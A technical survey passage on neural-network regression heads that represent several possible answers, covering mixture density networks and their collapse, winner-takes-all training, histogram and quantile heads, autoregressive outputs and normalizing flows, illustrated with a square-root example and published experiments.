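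Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Dropout sampling continues this after training, running the network perhaps 50 times on the same input to get several predictions. Training on squared error minimises the average loss over all these random subnetworks, and by the same algebra as before, that average is lowest when every subnetwork outputs m(x). Training therefore does not push some subnetworks towards +3 and others towards -3. Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over their weights, could in principle represent separate answers, but Guilhoto and colleagues note that in practice these networks tend to merge the answers into one broad peak.

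### Evidential regression

Evidential regression is meant to estimate both kinds of uncertainty from one run of one network. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) replaces the two outputs of the Gaussian head with four, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The spread of the possible means is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Averaging over that distribution gives a Student's t distribution for y, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian but still only one peak, so it cannot represent the answers at x = 9 either.

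Deep evidential regression's epistemic estimate is also open to doubt. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, concluded that the method is a heuristic, not an exact measurement of uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to model search clicks, cites later proofs that minimising the evidential loss does not calibrate the epistemic distribution, but still describes the result as a useful proxy.

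### What disagreement is good for

Disagreement among ensemble members helps identify what the network has not learned. It can show where new training examples would help most or when to hand a decision to a person. Averaging the members' predictions also improves them. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, notes that for a convex loss the ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members.

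In experiments mainly on image classification, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that epistemic uncertainty usually shrank as a power of the number of training examples but rarely became negligible, even with large datasets. Disagreement within an ensemble measures only part of this uncertainty, because the members can share the same mistake. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the avoidable loss of language models into a part due to disagreement, which averaging the members removes, and a part that all members share. Both shrank as models grew, but the shared part shrank faster. At the rates they measured, a tenfold increase in model size reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%.

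### Ensembles of networks that predict distributions

Each member of an ensemble can predict a Gaussian distribution. The usual method, as *NOMU* (2021) describes it, combines these predictions in an equally weighted mixture. The mixture's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. In the square example at x = 9, well-trained members all predict mean 0 and variance 9, so the mixture's variance is 9 + 0 = 9. The ensemble correctly attributes all the uncertainty to the data, but its mixture still has a single peak at 0 because the Gaussians are identical.

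If each member can represent several peaks, the ensemble can show both the possible answers and how well the network knows them. Suppose every member predicts narrow peaks at +3 and -3 with equal probability. The members agree completely. Now suppose half the members predict only +3 and the other half only -3. The averaged distribution is identical, but this time the members disagree. Entropy, a measure of the spread of a distribution, captures the difference:

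$$\text{disagreement}=H\!\left[\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k(y\mid x)\right]-\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}H\bigl[p_k(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Here H is entropy and p_k is the distribution that member k predicts. The disagreement is zero in the first case and log 2, or about 0.69, in the second.

*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) tested an ensemble on an artificial problem in which the output distribution has one peak for some inputs and several for others. The ensemble's members each predicted a mixture of five Gaussians. It reached a negative log-likelihood of 24.72, close to the 22.98 of the true distribution, while a single Gaussian scored 47.76. When the method requested new labels where the members disagreed most, the requests clustered around the boundary between the two kinds of input. Requests based on the variance of the predictions focused less on that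 boundary.

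## Mixture density networks

A network can represent separate answers if its head outputs several Gaussians and a probability for each. Bishop introduced this design in 1994 under the name mixture density network. The Gaussians are the components of the mixture. With m components and a target y made of c numbers, the predicted density is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x)\,\varphi_i(y\mid x),\qquad \varphi_i(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{c/2}\sigma_i^{c}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y-\mu_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

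Here α_i is the weight, or probability, of component i, μ_i is its centre and σ_i is its spread. The network computes all three from the input x. With enough components, such a mixture can approximate any density as closely as one likes.

### From raw outputs to a density

The last layer produces unrestricted numbers, but weights must be positive and sum to 1, and spreads must be positive. The head therefore applies a softmax to the raw outputs for the weights and an exponential to those for the spreads. It uses the raw outputs for the centres directly:

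$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(z_i^{\alpha})}{\sum_j\exp(z_j^{\alpha})},\qquad \sigma_i=\exp(z_i^{\sigma}),\qquad \mu_i=z_i^{\mu}$$

With m components and a target of c numbers, the network needs (c + 2)·m outputs, because each component has one output for its weight, one for its spread and c for its centre. Two components and a single target number need six outputs, as in the two-peaked head in the comparison by Baattrup and colleagues. Some heads compute the spread with the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), which grows more slowly than the exponential.

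In the square example at x = 9, the best two-component head has weights of ½, centres at +3 and -3, and spreads of 0.08. Its average negative log-likelihood (NLL) is -0.37, which matches that of the exact distribution to two decimals. The ideal Gaussian head has an average NLL of 2.52.

Training minimises the NLL, but a program should not compute the density first and take its logarithm afterwards. Suppose this head receives a target of 1.5 at x = 9. The target is 18 standard deviations from the nearer centre and has a density of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so the logarithm becomes minus infinity and training breaks down. The log-sum-exp formula avoids this by working with the logarithm of each term, a_i = log α_i + log φ_i:

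$$\log p(y\mid x)=a_{\max}+\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp(a_i-a_{\max})$$

The largest term in the sum is now exp(0) = 1, so the sum cannot underflow to zero. The NLL for the target of 1.5 is 161, which is large but usable.

### Responsibilities

The responsibility of component i for a target y is the share of the predicted density at y that comes from that component:

$$\gamma_i(x,y)=\frac{\alpha_i\,\varphi_i(y\mid x)}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,\varphi_j(y\mid x)}$$

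By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that component i produced the target, supposing that the mixture is correct. The responsibilities for one target sum to 1, and they make the gradients of the NLL short:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i^{\alpha}}=\alpha_i-\gamma_i,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu_i}=\gamma_i\,\frac{\mu_i-y}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i^{\sigma}}=\gamma_i\left(c-\frac{\lVert y-\mu_i\rVert^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

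Each example increases the weight of any component whose responsibility for it exceeds that component's current weight. It also pulls each component's centre towards the target, and widens the component if the target is further from the centre than expected from its spread. With a single component, the responsibility is always 1 and the gradients reduce to those of the Gaussian head.

Suppose that early in training the head has two components at x = 9, with centres at +1 and -1, spreads of 1 and equal weights. For a target of 3, the responsibilities are 0.998 and 0.002, and the pull on the nearer centre is about 200 times as strong as on the other. The reverse happens for a target of -3, so the two centres move apart towards +3 and -3.

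At a minimum of the loss, the gradients averaged over all targets for a given x are zero. It follows that each component's weight equals its average responsibility, and its centre is the average of the targets, weighted by its responsibility for each. Its squared spread is the average squared distance of the targets from the centre, per target dimension, with the same weights. Each component therefore still learns an average, as a network trained on squared error does, but only over its own share of the targets.

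### What to read off the mixture

For a target that is a single number, the mean and variance of the mixture are

$$\bar\mu=\sum_i\alpha_i\mu_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i\alpha_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

A network trained on squared error would output the mean of the mixture, so predicting the whole mixture loses nothing. The variance of the mixture has two terms, one from the width of the peaks and one from the distance between them. The mixture gives each term separately, whereas a Gaussian head gives only their sum.

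Some uses need a single predicted value, and one choice is the highest point of the density. Finding it takes an iterative search, but when the components barely overlap, it lies close to the centre of the component with the largest α_i/σ_iᶜ. Bishop also suggested using the centre of the component with the largest weight α_i, which is the most probable branch. The two rules can disagree. For example, a component with weight 0.9 and spread 0.5 is nine times as probable as one with weight 0.1 and spread 0.02, but has a lower peak. Choosing the largest weight is safer because a component can become much too narrow where data are sparse, which inflates its peak.

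To sample from the mixture, one picks a component at random according to the weights and then draws from its Gaussian. One run of the network supplies all the parameters, so drawing a thousand samples takes hardly more computation than drawing one.

The components can also have a physical meaning. Guilhoto and colleagues trained a mixture density network to predict which of three gravitational attractors captures a moving body, and each component came to represent one attractor. Plotting each component's weight against the starting conditions then showed where its outcome was likely.

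### Bishop's two experiments

The first experiment used an S-shaped curve. Bishop generated 1,000 points from

$$x=y+0.3\sin(2\pi y)+\varepsilon$$

with y at equal intervals between 0 and 1 and ε uniform between -0.1 and 0.1. Predicting x from y is easy, and a network with five hidden units trained on squared error did it very well. Predicting y from x is ambiguous in the middle of the range. Without the noise, x = 0.5 has solutions at y of about 0.21, 0.50 and 0.79. A network with 20 hidden units trained on squared error gave a poor fit even after careful tuning.

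A mixture density network with 20 hidden units and nine outputs, enough for three components, recovered the curve. It predicted one peak at each of x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, and three at x = 0.5. The component centres are continuous functions of x, and the number of peaks changed because two of the three weights fell almost to zero at each end of the range. The prediction from the most probable branch jumped between branches as x increased, but always lay well inside one of them. At inputs with a single answer, even the mean of the mixture was more accurate than the squared-error network, because the squared-error network had to make one fit to the whole dataset.

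The second experiment used a robot arm with two links of length 0.8 and 0.2 that moves in a plane. The network predicted the two joint angles from the position of the hand. The arm can reach some positions only with the elbow up, some only with the elbow down, and some either way. Bishop drew 1,000 random pairs of angles for training and another 1,000 for testing, and measured the distance between the desired position and the one the predicted angles produced.

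| Network | Components | Hidden units in the best network | RMS positioning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | none | 20 | 0.0578 |
| Mixture density network | 2 | 10 | 0.0053 |

The least-squares network failed most where both elbow positions were possible. The average of an elbow-up and an elbow-down solution is always a straight arm, so the hand ended up at the outer edge of its reach. Bishop used the test points to decide when to stop training, which lowers both networks' errors slightly but can't explain a tenfold gap. The error measures only the accuracy of the chosen branch, not of the probabilities that the network gave to the two branches.

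In *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks*, Hjorth (1999) applied the method to wind directions over the ocean. A satellite radar reading often fits two directions about 180 degrees apart. Because directions wrap around, Hjorth replaced the Gaussians with bell-shaped distributions on a circle. In one of the better networks, the highest peak was within 20 degrees of the target direction for 56.3% of 1,000 test readings, and at least one of the two highest peaks was that close for 72.2%. Choosing between the two peaks would require other information, such as the wind in neighbouring areas.

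### Why components merge

Mode collapse, the failure to represent some of the modes in the data, occurs in a mixture when its components coincide. If a mixture has two components with the same centre and spread, their responsibilities equal their mixture weights for any target, so their centres receive gradients in the same direction and their mixture weights receive none. If the mixture weights are also equal, the two components receive identical gradients and can never separate.

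In the square example at x = 9, suppose both components have centre 0 and spread 3. All three conditions for a minimum hold, and the mixture is the single wide Gaussian from before. Moving the centres apart to +δ and -δ lowers the loss, but only by about (δ/3)⁴/6, even with the best adjustment of the spreads. At δ = 0.3, a tenth of the way to the answers, the gain is about 0.00002 out of a possible 2.9. Gradient descent can take a very long time to move on a surface this flat, and the randomness in a batch of examples can easily hide a gain this small.

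Mathematicians have studied the simpler problem of fitting a mixture to one fixed distribution, with no input x. Chen and Xi (2020), in *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, showed that when the true components are far enough apart, every local minimum of the NLL has the same structure. In the bad minima, one fitted Gaussian covers several true components while several others share a single true component. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) constructs a mixture of three well-separated Gaussians for which the likelihood at a bad local optimum is arbitrarily worse than at the best one. It also proves that the number of random restarts needed to find a satisfactory solution can grow exponentially with the number of components.

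A component can also drop out because its weight reaches zero. Both α_i and γ_i are then close to zero, so training does not raise the weight again. *Comparing EM with GD in Mixture Models of Two Components* (2019) proves that, for mixtures over binary strings of length D, some solutions with only one component left are local minima. If half the strings are all ones and the other half all zeros, the average loss of the one-component solution exceeds the best possible by (D - 1) log 2.

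These theorems do not cover a neural network that produces a different mixture for each input, but experiments with networks show similar behaviour. Hjorth repeated Bishop's S-curve problem with noisier data and 300 training points. Two runs of the same three-component network, differing only in their random starting weights, had errors of 0.00060 and 0.01158, which differ by a factor of about 20.

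### Components that shrink onto a data point

The likelihood of a mixture has no upper limit. If a component with weight 0.01 and a spread of 10⁻⁶ is centered exactly on one training target, it gives that target a density of about 4,000, and each further tenfold reduction in spread lowers the example's NLL by another 2.3. Reserving 1% of the probability for this component raises the NLL of each other example by only about 0.01. A Gaussian head can have the same problem only where the network fits a target exactly, and the narrow spread then raises the NLL of every other target with a similar input. In a mixture, other components can cover those targets.

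The exponential keeps a spread above zero but lets it get arbitrarily close, so current practice adds a floor. *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) uses a head with eight components for a target of four numbers, and computes the spreads with a softplus plus a fixed minimum. It also adds a small penalty to the loss. If the predicted spreads are right, the squared error in units of those spreads averages 4, and the penalty grows as the batch average moves away from that value. To keep the weights stable, the softmax temperature changes gradually over the first half of training.

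### How many components

Bishop advised using at least as many components as the mapping has branches and expected extra ones to do little harm, since the network can set their weights near zero or place them on top of each other. On the S-curve, five components gave almost the same result as three. But on Hjorth's wind data, a network with 36 components, whose positions he had fixed in advance, predicted several spurious peaks for one reading, while 18 components produced the expected two. The network with 36 components still had a slightly better likelihood, so likelihood alone may not be enough to choose the right number.

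### Better starting points and fixed components

The simplest way to keep components from merging is to start them far apart. Hjorth grouped the training targets into m clusters and set each component's starting centre to the middle of one cluster. He also recommended fairly large random starting weights in the network, because small ones leave the components nearly identical.

He went further and fixed the components altogether. On the S-curve, he spread 30 components of equal width evenly between 0 and 1 and trained the network to output only their mixture weights, with a penalty on large network weights. The average error over three runs was 0.00073, compared with 0.00458 for the best configuration of the standard design. The standard network's best single run had an error slightly below 0.00073, so the gain came from reliability. With fixed components, however, the most probable values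 tended to fall at a few positions.

### Winner-takes-all training

Another approach postpones the probabilities and first finds the possible answers. The network outputs K guesses for each input, and training corrects only the guess closest to the observed target:

$$L=\min_{k}\,\lVert f_k(x)-y\rVert^2$$

This amounts to a mixture whose responsibilities are all 0 or 1. The guesses divide the target space into cells, each containing the points nearest to one guess. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) reviews the proof that at the optimum each guess is the mean of the targets in its own cell. At x = 9, two guesses divide the target space into positive and negative numbers and settle at +3 and -3.

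Winner-takes-all training has its own form of collapse. If the guesses start at +1 and +8, the first is nearer to both targets, 3 and -3. Only the first is ever updated, so it moves to their average, 0, and the second stays at +8.

Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, removed most of this problem by correcting all the guesses at first, then only the nearest half, and so on down to one. They called this evolving winner-takes-all, and compared it with an earlier relaxed version that also corrects every losing guess slightly. They tested both on a simulated road crossing, where the network predicted the position of a car or pedestrian 20 frames ahead. Because they wrote the simulation's rules, they knew the true distribution and could measure the earth mover's distance to it. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the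 other by moving probability, so lower is better.

| Training of the 40 guesses | Error of the closest guess | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 6.96 | 3.94 |
| Relaxed | 7.94 | 2.82 |
| Evolving | 9.84 | 1.89 |

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. The error of the closest guess is low for a method that covers every conceivable outcome, even if some of its guesses are absurd. Studies that report only this error can therefore favour a method with a worse distribution.

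A second small network then grouped the 40 guesses into a mixture of four components, and a final round of training on the NLL adjusted the whole model. On the simulated crossing, this method had an NLL of 8.33 and an earth mover's distance of 1.57, compared with 9.20 and 1.83 for an ordinary mixture density network. A single-peaked distribution had an NLL of 26.13. The ordinary network had the same careful starting point and still collapsed often, so the benefit came from the grouping stage.

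On real drone footage of a university campus, the NLL fell from 9.71 to 9.33. The simpler method of having a network predict a probability for every pixel did almost as well, at 9.35.

The guesses alone do not include probabilities. If 90% of the targets at x = 9 were near +3, two guesses would still settle at +3 and -3. Letzelter and colleagues describe using extra outputs to learn how often each guess wins. To obtain a density, they place a bell-shaped curve on each guess, cut it off at the edge of the cell and scale it to the cell's probability. The cut prevents wide curves from putting probability in neighbouring cells. If training finds the best guesses and probabilities, the predicted distribution then approaches the true one as the number of guesses grows, whatever the width of the curves.

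### Natural-gradient training

A mixture component that covers several modes has a large variance. The gradient for its mean is divided by that variance, which slows training of the Gaussian head. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (Chen, Bayrooti and Morad, 2026) removes the division.

Their starting point is expectation maximisation (EM), a classic algorithm for mixtures that alternates between computing the responsibilities and refitting the components with the responsibilities held constant. For a network trained by gradient descent, this change of view alone makes no difference, because the gradient is identical to that of the NLL. But with the responsibilities held constant, the loss splits into one part for the weights and one for each component. For each part it is easy to compute the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change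 in a parameter changes the predicted distribution. Dividing the gradient by the Fisher information gives the natural gradient, and for the centre of a component it is

$$\frac{\gamma_i}{\alpha_i}\,(\mu_i-y)$$

The variance has cancelled, so a wide component moves as readily as a narrow one. With a single component, this is the gradient of squared error, as in β-NLL with β = 1. Identical components still receive identical steps, so they need different starting points.

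According to the paper's abstract, the natural gradient converges up to ten times faster than the ordinary gradient. That figure comes from a toy problem of fitting two Gaussians directly to points from two well-separated clusters in a plane, without a neural network. At a learning rate of 0.01, the natural gradient converged in about 500 steps and the ordinary gradient in more than 5,000.

Chen and colleagues measured collapse by the entropy of the two mixture weights, which is 0.693 when both are ½ and 0 when one component has all the probability. On the toy problem with a learning rate of 0.1, the entropy was 0.010 with the ordinary gradient and 0.660 with the natural one. They then trained networks on two sine curves that cross, where y lies on either curve with equal probability. With the natural gradient, the entropy reached 0.693 at all three learning rates. With the ordinary gradient,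 it averaged 0.416, 0.555 and 0.413 over five runs at each rate. These averages and their standard deviations are almost exactly what would result if two, one and two of the five runs had collapsed completely and the rest had succeeded. Whether a run collapsed depended on the network's random starting weights.

On larger problems the gains were smaller and less consistent. When predicting the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit from its label, a three-component mixture reached an NLL of -1,530 with the natural gradient and -1,393 with the ordinary one. On three small standard datasets with the Adam optimiser, the natural gradient gave a better NLL for robot-arm movement (-1.73 against -1.67) and building energy (-3.29 against -3.09), but a worse one for house prices (-0.39 against -0.67), where it overfitted. With another optimiser, KFAC, the natural gradient did much worse on the robot-arm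 data (-0.69 against -1.64). The extra computation was negligible, with 10,000 steps taking 9.38 seconds instead of 9.33.

### Targets with many dimensions

Bishop's components have the same spread in every direction. A target whose values are correlated, such as the x and y positions of a car on a diagonal road, needs either many of these round components in a row or fewer stretched and tilted ones. Kruse (2020), in *Training Mixture Density Networks with full covariance matrices*, explains how a network can output tilted components by predicting a triangular matrix U for each one, with exponentials on the diagonal, and using UᵀU as the inverse of the covariance matrix. This always gives a valid Gaussian, and the determinant needed for the NLL is a product of diagonal entries.

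For a target with c dimensions, each tilted component needs 1 + c + c(c + 1)/2 outputs, which is 15 for four dimensions and 308,505 for a 784-pixel image. In their digit experiment, Chen and colleagues avoided needing so many outputs by giving each pixel its own spread and ignoring correlations between pixels within a component.

The amount of data needed also grows with the number of target dimensions, c. Guilhoto and colleagues cite results showing that the number of examples required for a given accuracy is proportional to m·c², provided that the true distribution is close to a mixture of m Gaussians. Going from 4 to 20 dimensions then takes 25 times as much data. They recommend mixtures for targets of up to about 20 dimensions and datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples, where they found that mixtures did as well as or better than flow matching.

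Training also becomes harder in high dimensions, because responsibilities become all-or-nothing. Suppose two components have equal weights and spreads, and their squared distances from the target, per dimension and in units of the variance, are 1.0 and 1.1. Their responsibilities differ by a factor of 1.05 in one dimension and about 10¹⁷ in 784 dimensions. Whichever component starts slightly closer then receives essentially the whole gradient, and the others may never move, as with the unlucky guess in winner-takes-all training.

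Gaussian components also fit some shapes badly in any number of dimensions. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* gives the examples of heavy tails, which cosmic rays striking a detector can cause, and sharp boundaries. In the square example at x = 25, the two peaks lie at the boundaries of the allowed range, +5 and -5, which cut each peak in half. A Gaussian centred at 5 would place half of its probability on impossible values, and a closer fit needs several narrow components near the edge.

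The number of modes can also multiply when the target has several values. A list of ten values, each from its own copy of the square example with its own x, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 modes because each value has two. A single mixture over the list needs a component for each mode. Ten separate heads with two components each would represent the same distribution with 60 outputs, but only because the ten values are independent given the inputs. If the signs had to agree, as they might for successive positions of one moving object, separate heads would mostly produce lists with mixed signs, which would never occur in the data.

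## Bins, quantiles, autoregressive outputs and normalizing flows

Gaussian components can merge during training, and they fit sharp edges and irregular shapes badly. A histogram avoids both problems because its bars stay in place and only their heights change.

### Bins

To build a binned head, one cuts the range of the target into K intervals and has the network output K numbers. A softmax turns these into probabilities h₁, …, h_K, one for each bin. Training is then ordinary classification. The loss for one example is the cross-entropy, -log h_b, where b is the bin that contains the target. Dividing a bin's probability by its width w gives a density, so

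$$-\log p(y\mid x)=-\log h_b(x)+\log w_b$$

The bin widths are fixed, so minimising cross-entropy also minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and at the optimum each h_i equals the true probability of its bin. Each training example directly raises the probability of its own bin, whereas a mixture component may have to move far to reach a neglected mode.

In the square example, ten bins of width 1 cover [-5, 5]. At x = 9 the peaks lie at ±3, exactly on bin boundaries, so each of the four bins next to them gets about a quarter of the probability and the other six get almost none. The average NLL is log 4, or 1.39, which is much better than the Gaussian head's 2.52 but far from the exact -0.37. At x = 12.25 the peaks fall in the middle of two bins and the NLL is 0.69. At x = 1 the bins are too coarse to show the true density's modes at ±1. The two bins that meet at zero hold 31% each and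 their outer neighbours 19% each, so the histogram has a single hump at 0.

Rehman, Tan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* that a histogram with equal bins has an unavoidable excess NLL. This excess is the average, weighted by bin probability, of the NLL added by treating the density inside each bin as flat. At x = 9 it is 1.76 with ten bins and about 0.06 with a hundred.

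Finer bins hold fewer examples each, and cross-entropy does not share information between neighbouring bins. Suppose the target is 3.5 and two forecasts both give 10% to the correct bin. The first puts the remaining 90% in an adjacent bin, and the second puts it in the bin from -5 to -4. Cross-entropy is the same for both, as *Distribution Learning for Molecular Regression* (2024) points out, and here it equals 2.30. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) would be 0.81 for the first and 6.48 for the second if each bin's probability sits at its centre.

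Uneven bins can give finer resolution where the data are dense. *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* (2026) uses this approach with only 25 bins for each feature of a fly's movement. To draw a continuous value, the model picks a bin and then one of 500 training values stored for that bin. Rehman and colleagues instead add uniform noise to the bin's centre. A plain histogram gives no probability to targets outside its range, so some heads attach a Gaussian tail at each end.

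### Smoothed labels and heads that report only a mean

The histogram loss shares information between neighbouring bins by blurring the label. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, place a Gaussian of fixed width σ on the observed target and let c_i be its area over bin i. The loss becomes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i\log h_i(x)$$

They proved that the best histogram then matches the true density blurred by that Gaussian. With a hundred bins and σ equal to the bin width, as in most of their experiments, the standard deviation of each peak at x = 9 rises from 0.08 to 0.13. Because the same blur applies to every input, *VeloBins* (2026), a method for estimating a drone's velocity from motion sensors, adjusts the label's width to the size of the network's error.

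Blurring matters little when only the histogram's mean is needed, as it is for many binned heads. Imani and colleagues proved that the mean of the best histogram lies within half a bin width of the true mean if the bins cover the whole range. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) applied this loss to value functions, which estimate how much reward an agent will collect. Replacing squared error with this loss roughly doubled performance when one network learned many Atari games. The agent's estimate was the probability-weighted average of the bin centres.

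Imani and colleagues looked for the source of such gains. When they predicted the position of an X-ray slice in the body, the mean absolute error on test data was 0.176 with squared error, 0.153 with a mixture density network and 0.098 with the histogram loss. Root mean squared error (RMSE) did not improve (0.267 against 0.274). They concluded that the gains come from easier optimisation rather than from the extra information in a distribution. For instance, shifting a sine curve away from zero slowed fitting with squared error but did not affect the histogram loss.

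A binned head that reports only its mean outputs 0 at x = 9, as a network trained on squared error does. *Error Aware Distribution Prediction for Lightweight Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) also reports the variance of the bins, which gives the same two numbers as a Gaussian head, a mean and a variance. Both summaries discard the separate modes that the histogram contains.

### Quantiles

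A quantile head fixes the probabilities in advance and predicts the positions. The quantile at level τ is the value that the target falls below with probability τ. For each level, the network outputs a number q, and training minimises the pinball loss:

$$\rho_\tau(q,y)=\tau\,(y-q)+\max(q-y,\,0)$$

At τ = 0.9, the pinball loss is 0.9 per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 0.1 when it is too high. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the prediction q is F(q) - τ, where F is the cumulative distribution, so the τ-quantile minimizes it. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error and the output is the median. Averaging the pinball loss over all levels τ and doubling it gives the CRPS.

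The quantiles form a rising curve when plotted against their levels, and the density at any point is 1 divided by the slope there. The curve is nearly flat at a mode and steep in a gap between modes. At x = 9, the quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.4 lie between -3.07 and -2.93, and those at levels 0.6 to 0.9 lie between 2.93 and 3.07. The median can fall almost anywhere between these two groups.

Recovering a density from a few quantiles requires interpolation, which puts probability in the gap between the modes. Linear interpolation between the 0.4 and 0.6 quantiles spreads 20% of the probability there. With 49 evenly spaced levels, 4% would still end up in the gap. Putting 20% there raises the CRPS at x = 9 by only about 0.02, from 1.52, but it raises the NLL by at least 0.22.

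Separate quantile outputs can also cross, so that the predicted 0.6 quantile lies below the 0.4 quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. Sorting the outputs removes the crossing and never increases the total pinball loss. The loss at each level τ is τ(y - q) + max(q - y, 0). Sorting leaves the sum of the max terms unchanged, and the sum of the τ(y - q) terms is lowest when the largest outputs are assigned to the highest levels.

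Quantiles require values that can be ordered. Pairs of joint angles have no natural order, so a quantile head can describe the distribution of each angle but not how the two vary together.

### Targets with several coordinates

Suppose that a target has two coordinates and two equally likely answers, (+1, +1) and (-1, -1). A separate head for each coordinate learns correctly that its coordinate is +1 half the time and -1 half the time. Sampling the heads independently gives

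| | Second coordinate +1 | Second coordinate -1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First coordinate +1** | ¼ | ¼ |
| **First coordinate -1** | ¼ | ¼ |

Half the samples are combinations that never occur. Each head is perfectly calibrated, so testing the coordinates one at a time would not reveal the error, but the joint cross-entropy is log 4 instead of log 2.

A grid of bins over the plane can represent the joint distribution of two coordinates. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) uses such a grid to predict a person's outcomes with and without a treatment, and surrounds it with eight outer regions for the tails. But with 100 bins per coordinate, two coordinates need 10,000 cells and seven need 10¹⁴.

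The chain rule of probability avoids the grid:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_d\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}p(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

An autoregressive head predicts one coordinate at a time, with the earlier coordinates as extra input. In the example, it draws the first coordinate as +1 or -1 with equal probability, then puts all its probability for the second on the matching sign. Each step needs only a one-dimensional head, such as a histogram with a hundred outputs, and the NLL of the whole target is the sum of the per-step NLLs.

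During training, the network receives the true earlier coordinates as input, so it can compute all the steps in parallel. Sampling is sequential and takes one network run per coordinate. Each run uses the values already drawn, so an unlikely first value can lead to inputs that did not occur in training. The chain rule holds for any order of the coordinates, but some orders may be easier to learn than others, and some data, such as the atoms in a molecule, have no natural order.

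Some robot controllers built on language models use this scheme, including Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) and the open-weight OpenVLA (2024). Both describe one step of an arm with seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. They divide each number's range into 256 bins and generate the bins as tokens, the units of text a language model produces. If the arm can pass an obstacle on either side, and each side needs its own wrist angle, the rotation tokens can match the side set by the earlier position tokens.

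This design limits precision and speed. If the bins cover movements of up to 5 cm in either direction, each is about 0.4 mm wide. A robot that receives 50 commands a second needs 350 tokens for one second of movement, and neighbouring commands are so similar that a model can reach a low loss by copying the previous one. Physical Intelligence's FAST (2025) therefore compresses a stretch of movement before tokenizing it.

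### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow turns random noise into a sample of the target with an invertible function. It draws z from a standard Gaussian and outputs y = g_x(z), where the network computes the shape of g_x from the input x. When the function stretches a short interval of z to ten times its length, the same probability covers ten times the distance, so the density falls by a factor of ten. This is the change-of-variables formula. For a single target number it reads

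$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\varphi(z)}{|g_x'(z)|},\qquad z=g_x^{-1}(y)$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Training runs each observed target backwards through the function to find its z and minimises the exact NLL. With g_x(z) = μ(x) + σ(x)z, the flow is just a Gaussian head. More flexible flows use a spline, a rising curve made of short smooth pieces, and apply several such functions in turn.

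For a target with d coordinates, the derivative becomes the determinant of a d × d matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, which is slow to compute in general. Practical flows use transformations with a triangular Jacobian, because its determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. One common layer leaves half the coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for the other half.

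Baattrup and colleagues tested a flow with four spline layers on the square example. Its average CRPS was 1.285, compared with 1.286 for the two-component mixture, 1.509 for the Gaussian head and 2.487 for the point prediction. The flow had 74,596 weights and took about seven minutes to train, while the mixture had 50,566 and took about one minute. The flow needed no special initialization, whereas the mixture often collapsed until they initialized its two centres at +1 and -1.

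### Bridges between separated modes

A flow is continuous and its Gaussian noise forms one connected region, so its output is connected too. At x = 9, an increasing function that maps about half the noise to values near -3 and the rest to values near +3 must cross the gap near z = 0, and noise in that crossing produces targets between the modes. Guilhoto and colleagues call this strip of probability a bridge and note that it can correspond to physically impossible states.

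The width of the bridge depends on how steep the function can be. If its slope never exceeds 100, crossing from -2.7 to 2.7 takes an interval of z at least 0.054 long, which holds about 2% of the noise. A maximum slope of 1,000 reduces this to 0.2%. Matching the true density of 10⁻⁷⁰ at y = 0 would require a slope of about 4 × 10⁶⁹.

The connectedness theorem therefore rules out an exact fit only where the density between the modes is exactly zero. In the square example an exact flow exists, but no trained network would come close to it in the gap. The training loss barely penalizes this error, since a bridge holding 2% of the probability mass raises the average NLL by only about 0.02. One bad sample in fifty hardly changes a histogram of thousands of predictions, but it could make a robot drive into the obstacle it was supposed to go around.

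Steep functions are also numerically unstable. Rehman and colleagues cite this as a reason to avoid flows for molecules, whose stable shapes are separated by high energy barriers. The constraint comes from starting with a single Gaussian, so a flow can avoid it by starting from a mixture, but this requires choosing the number of components. Autoregressive histograms don't have this constraint because neighbouring bins can have any probabilities.

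### Comparisons on molecules and tables

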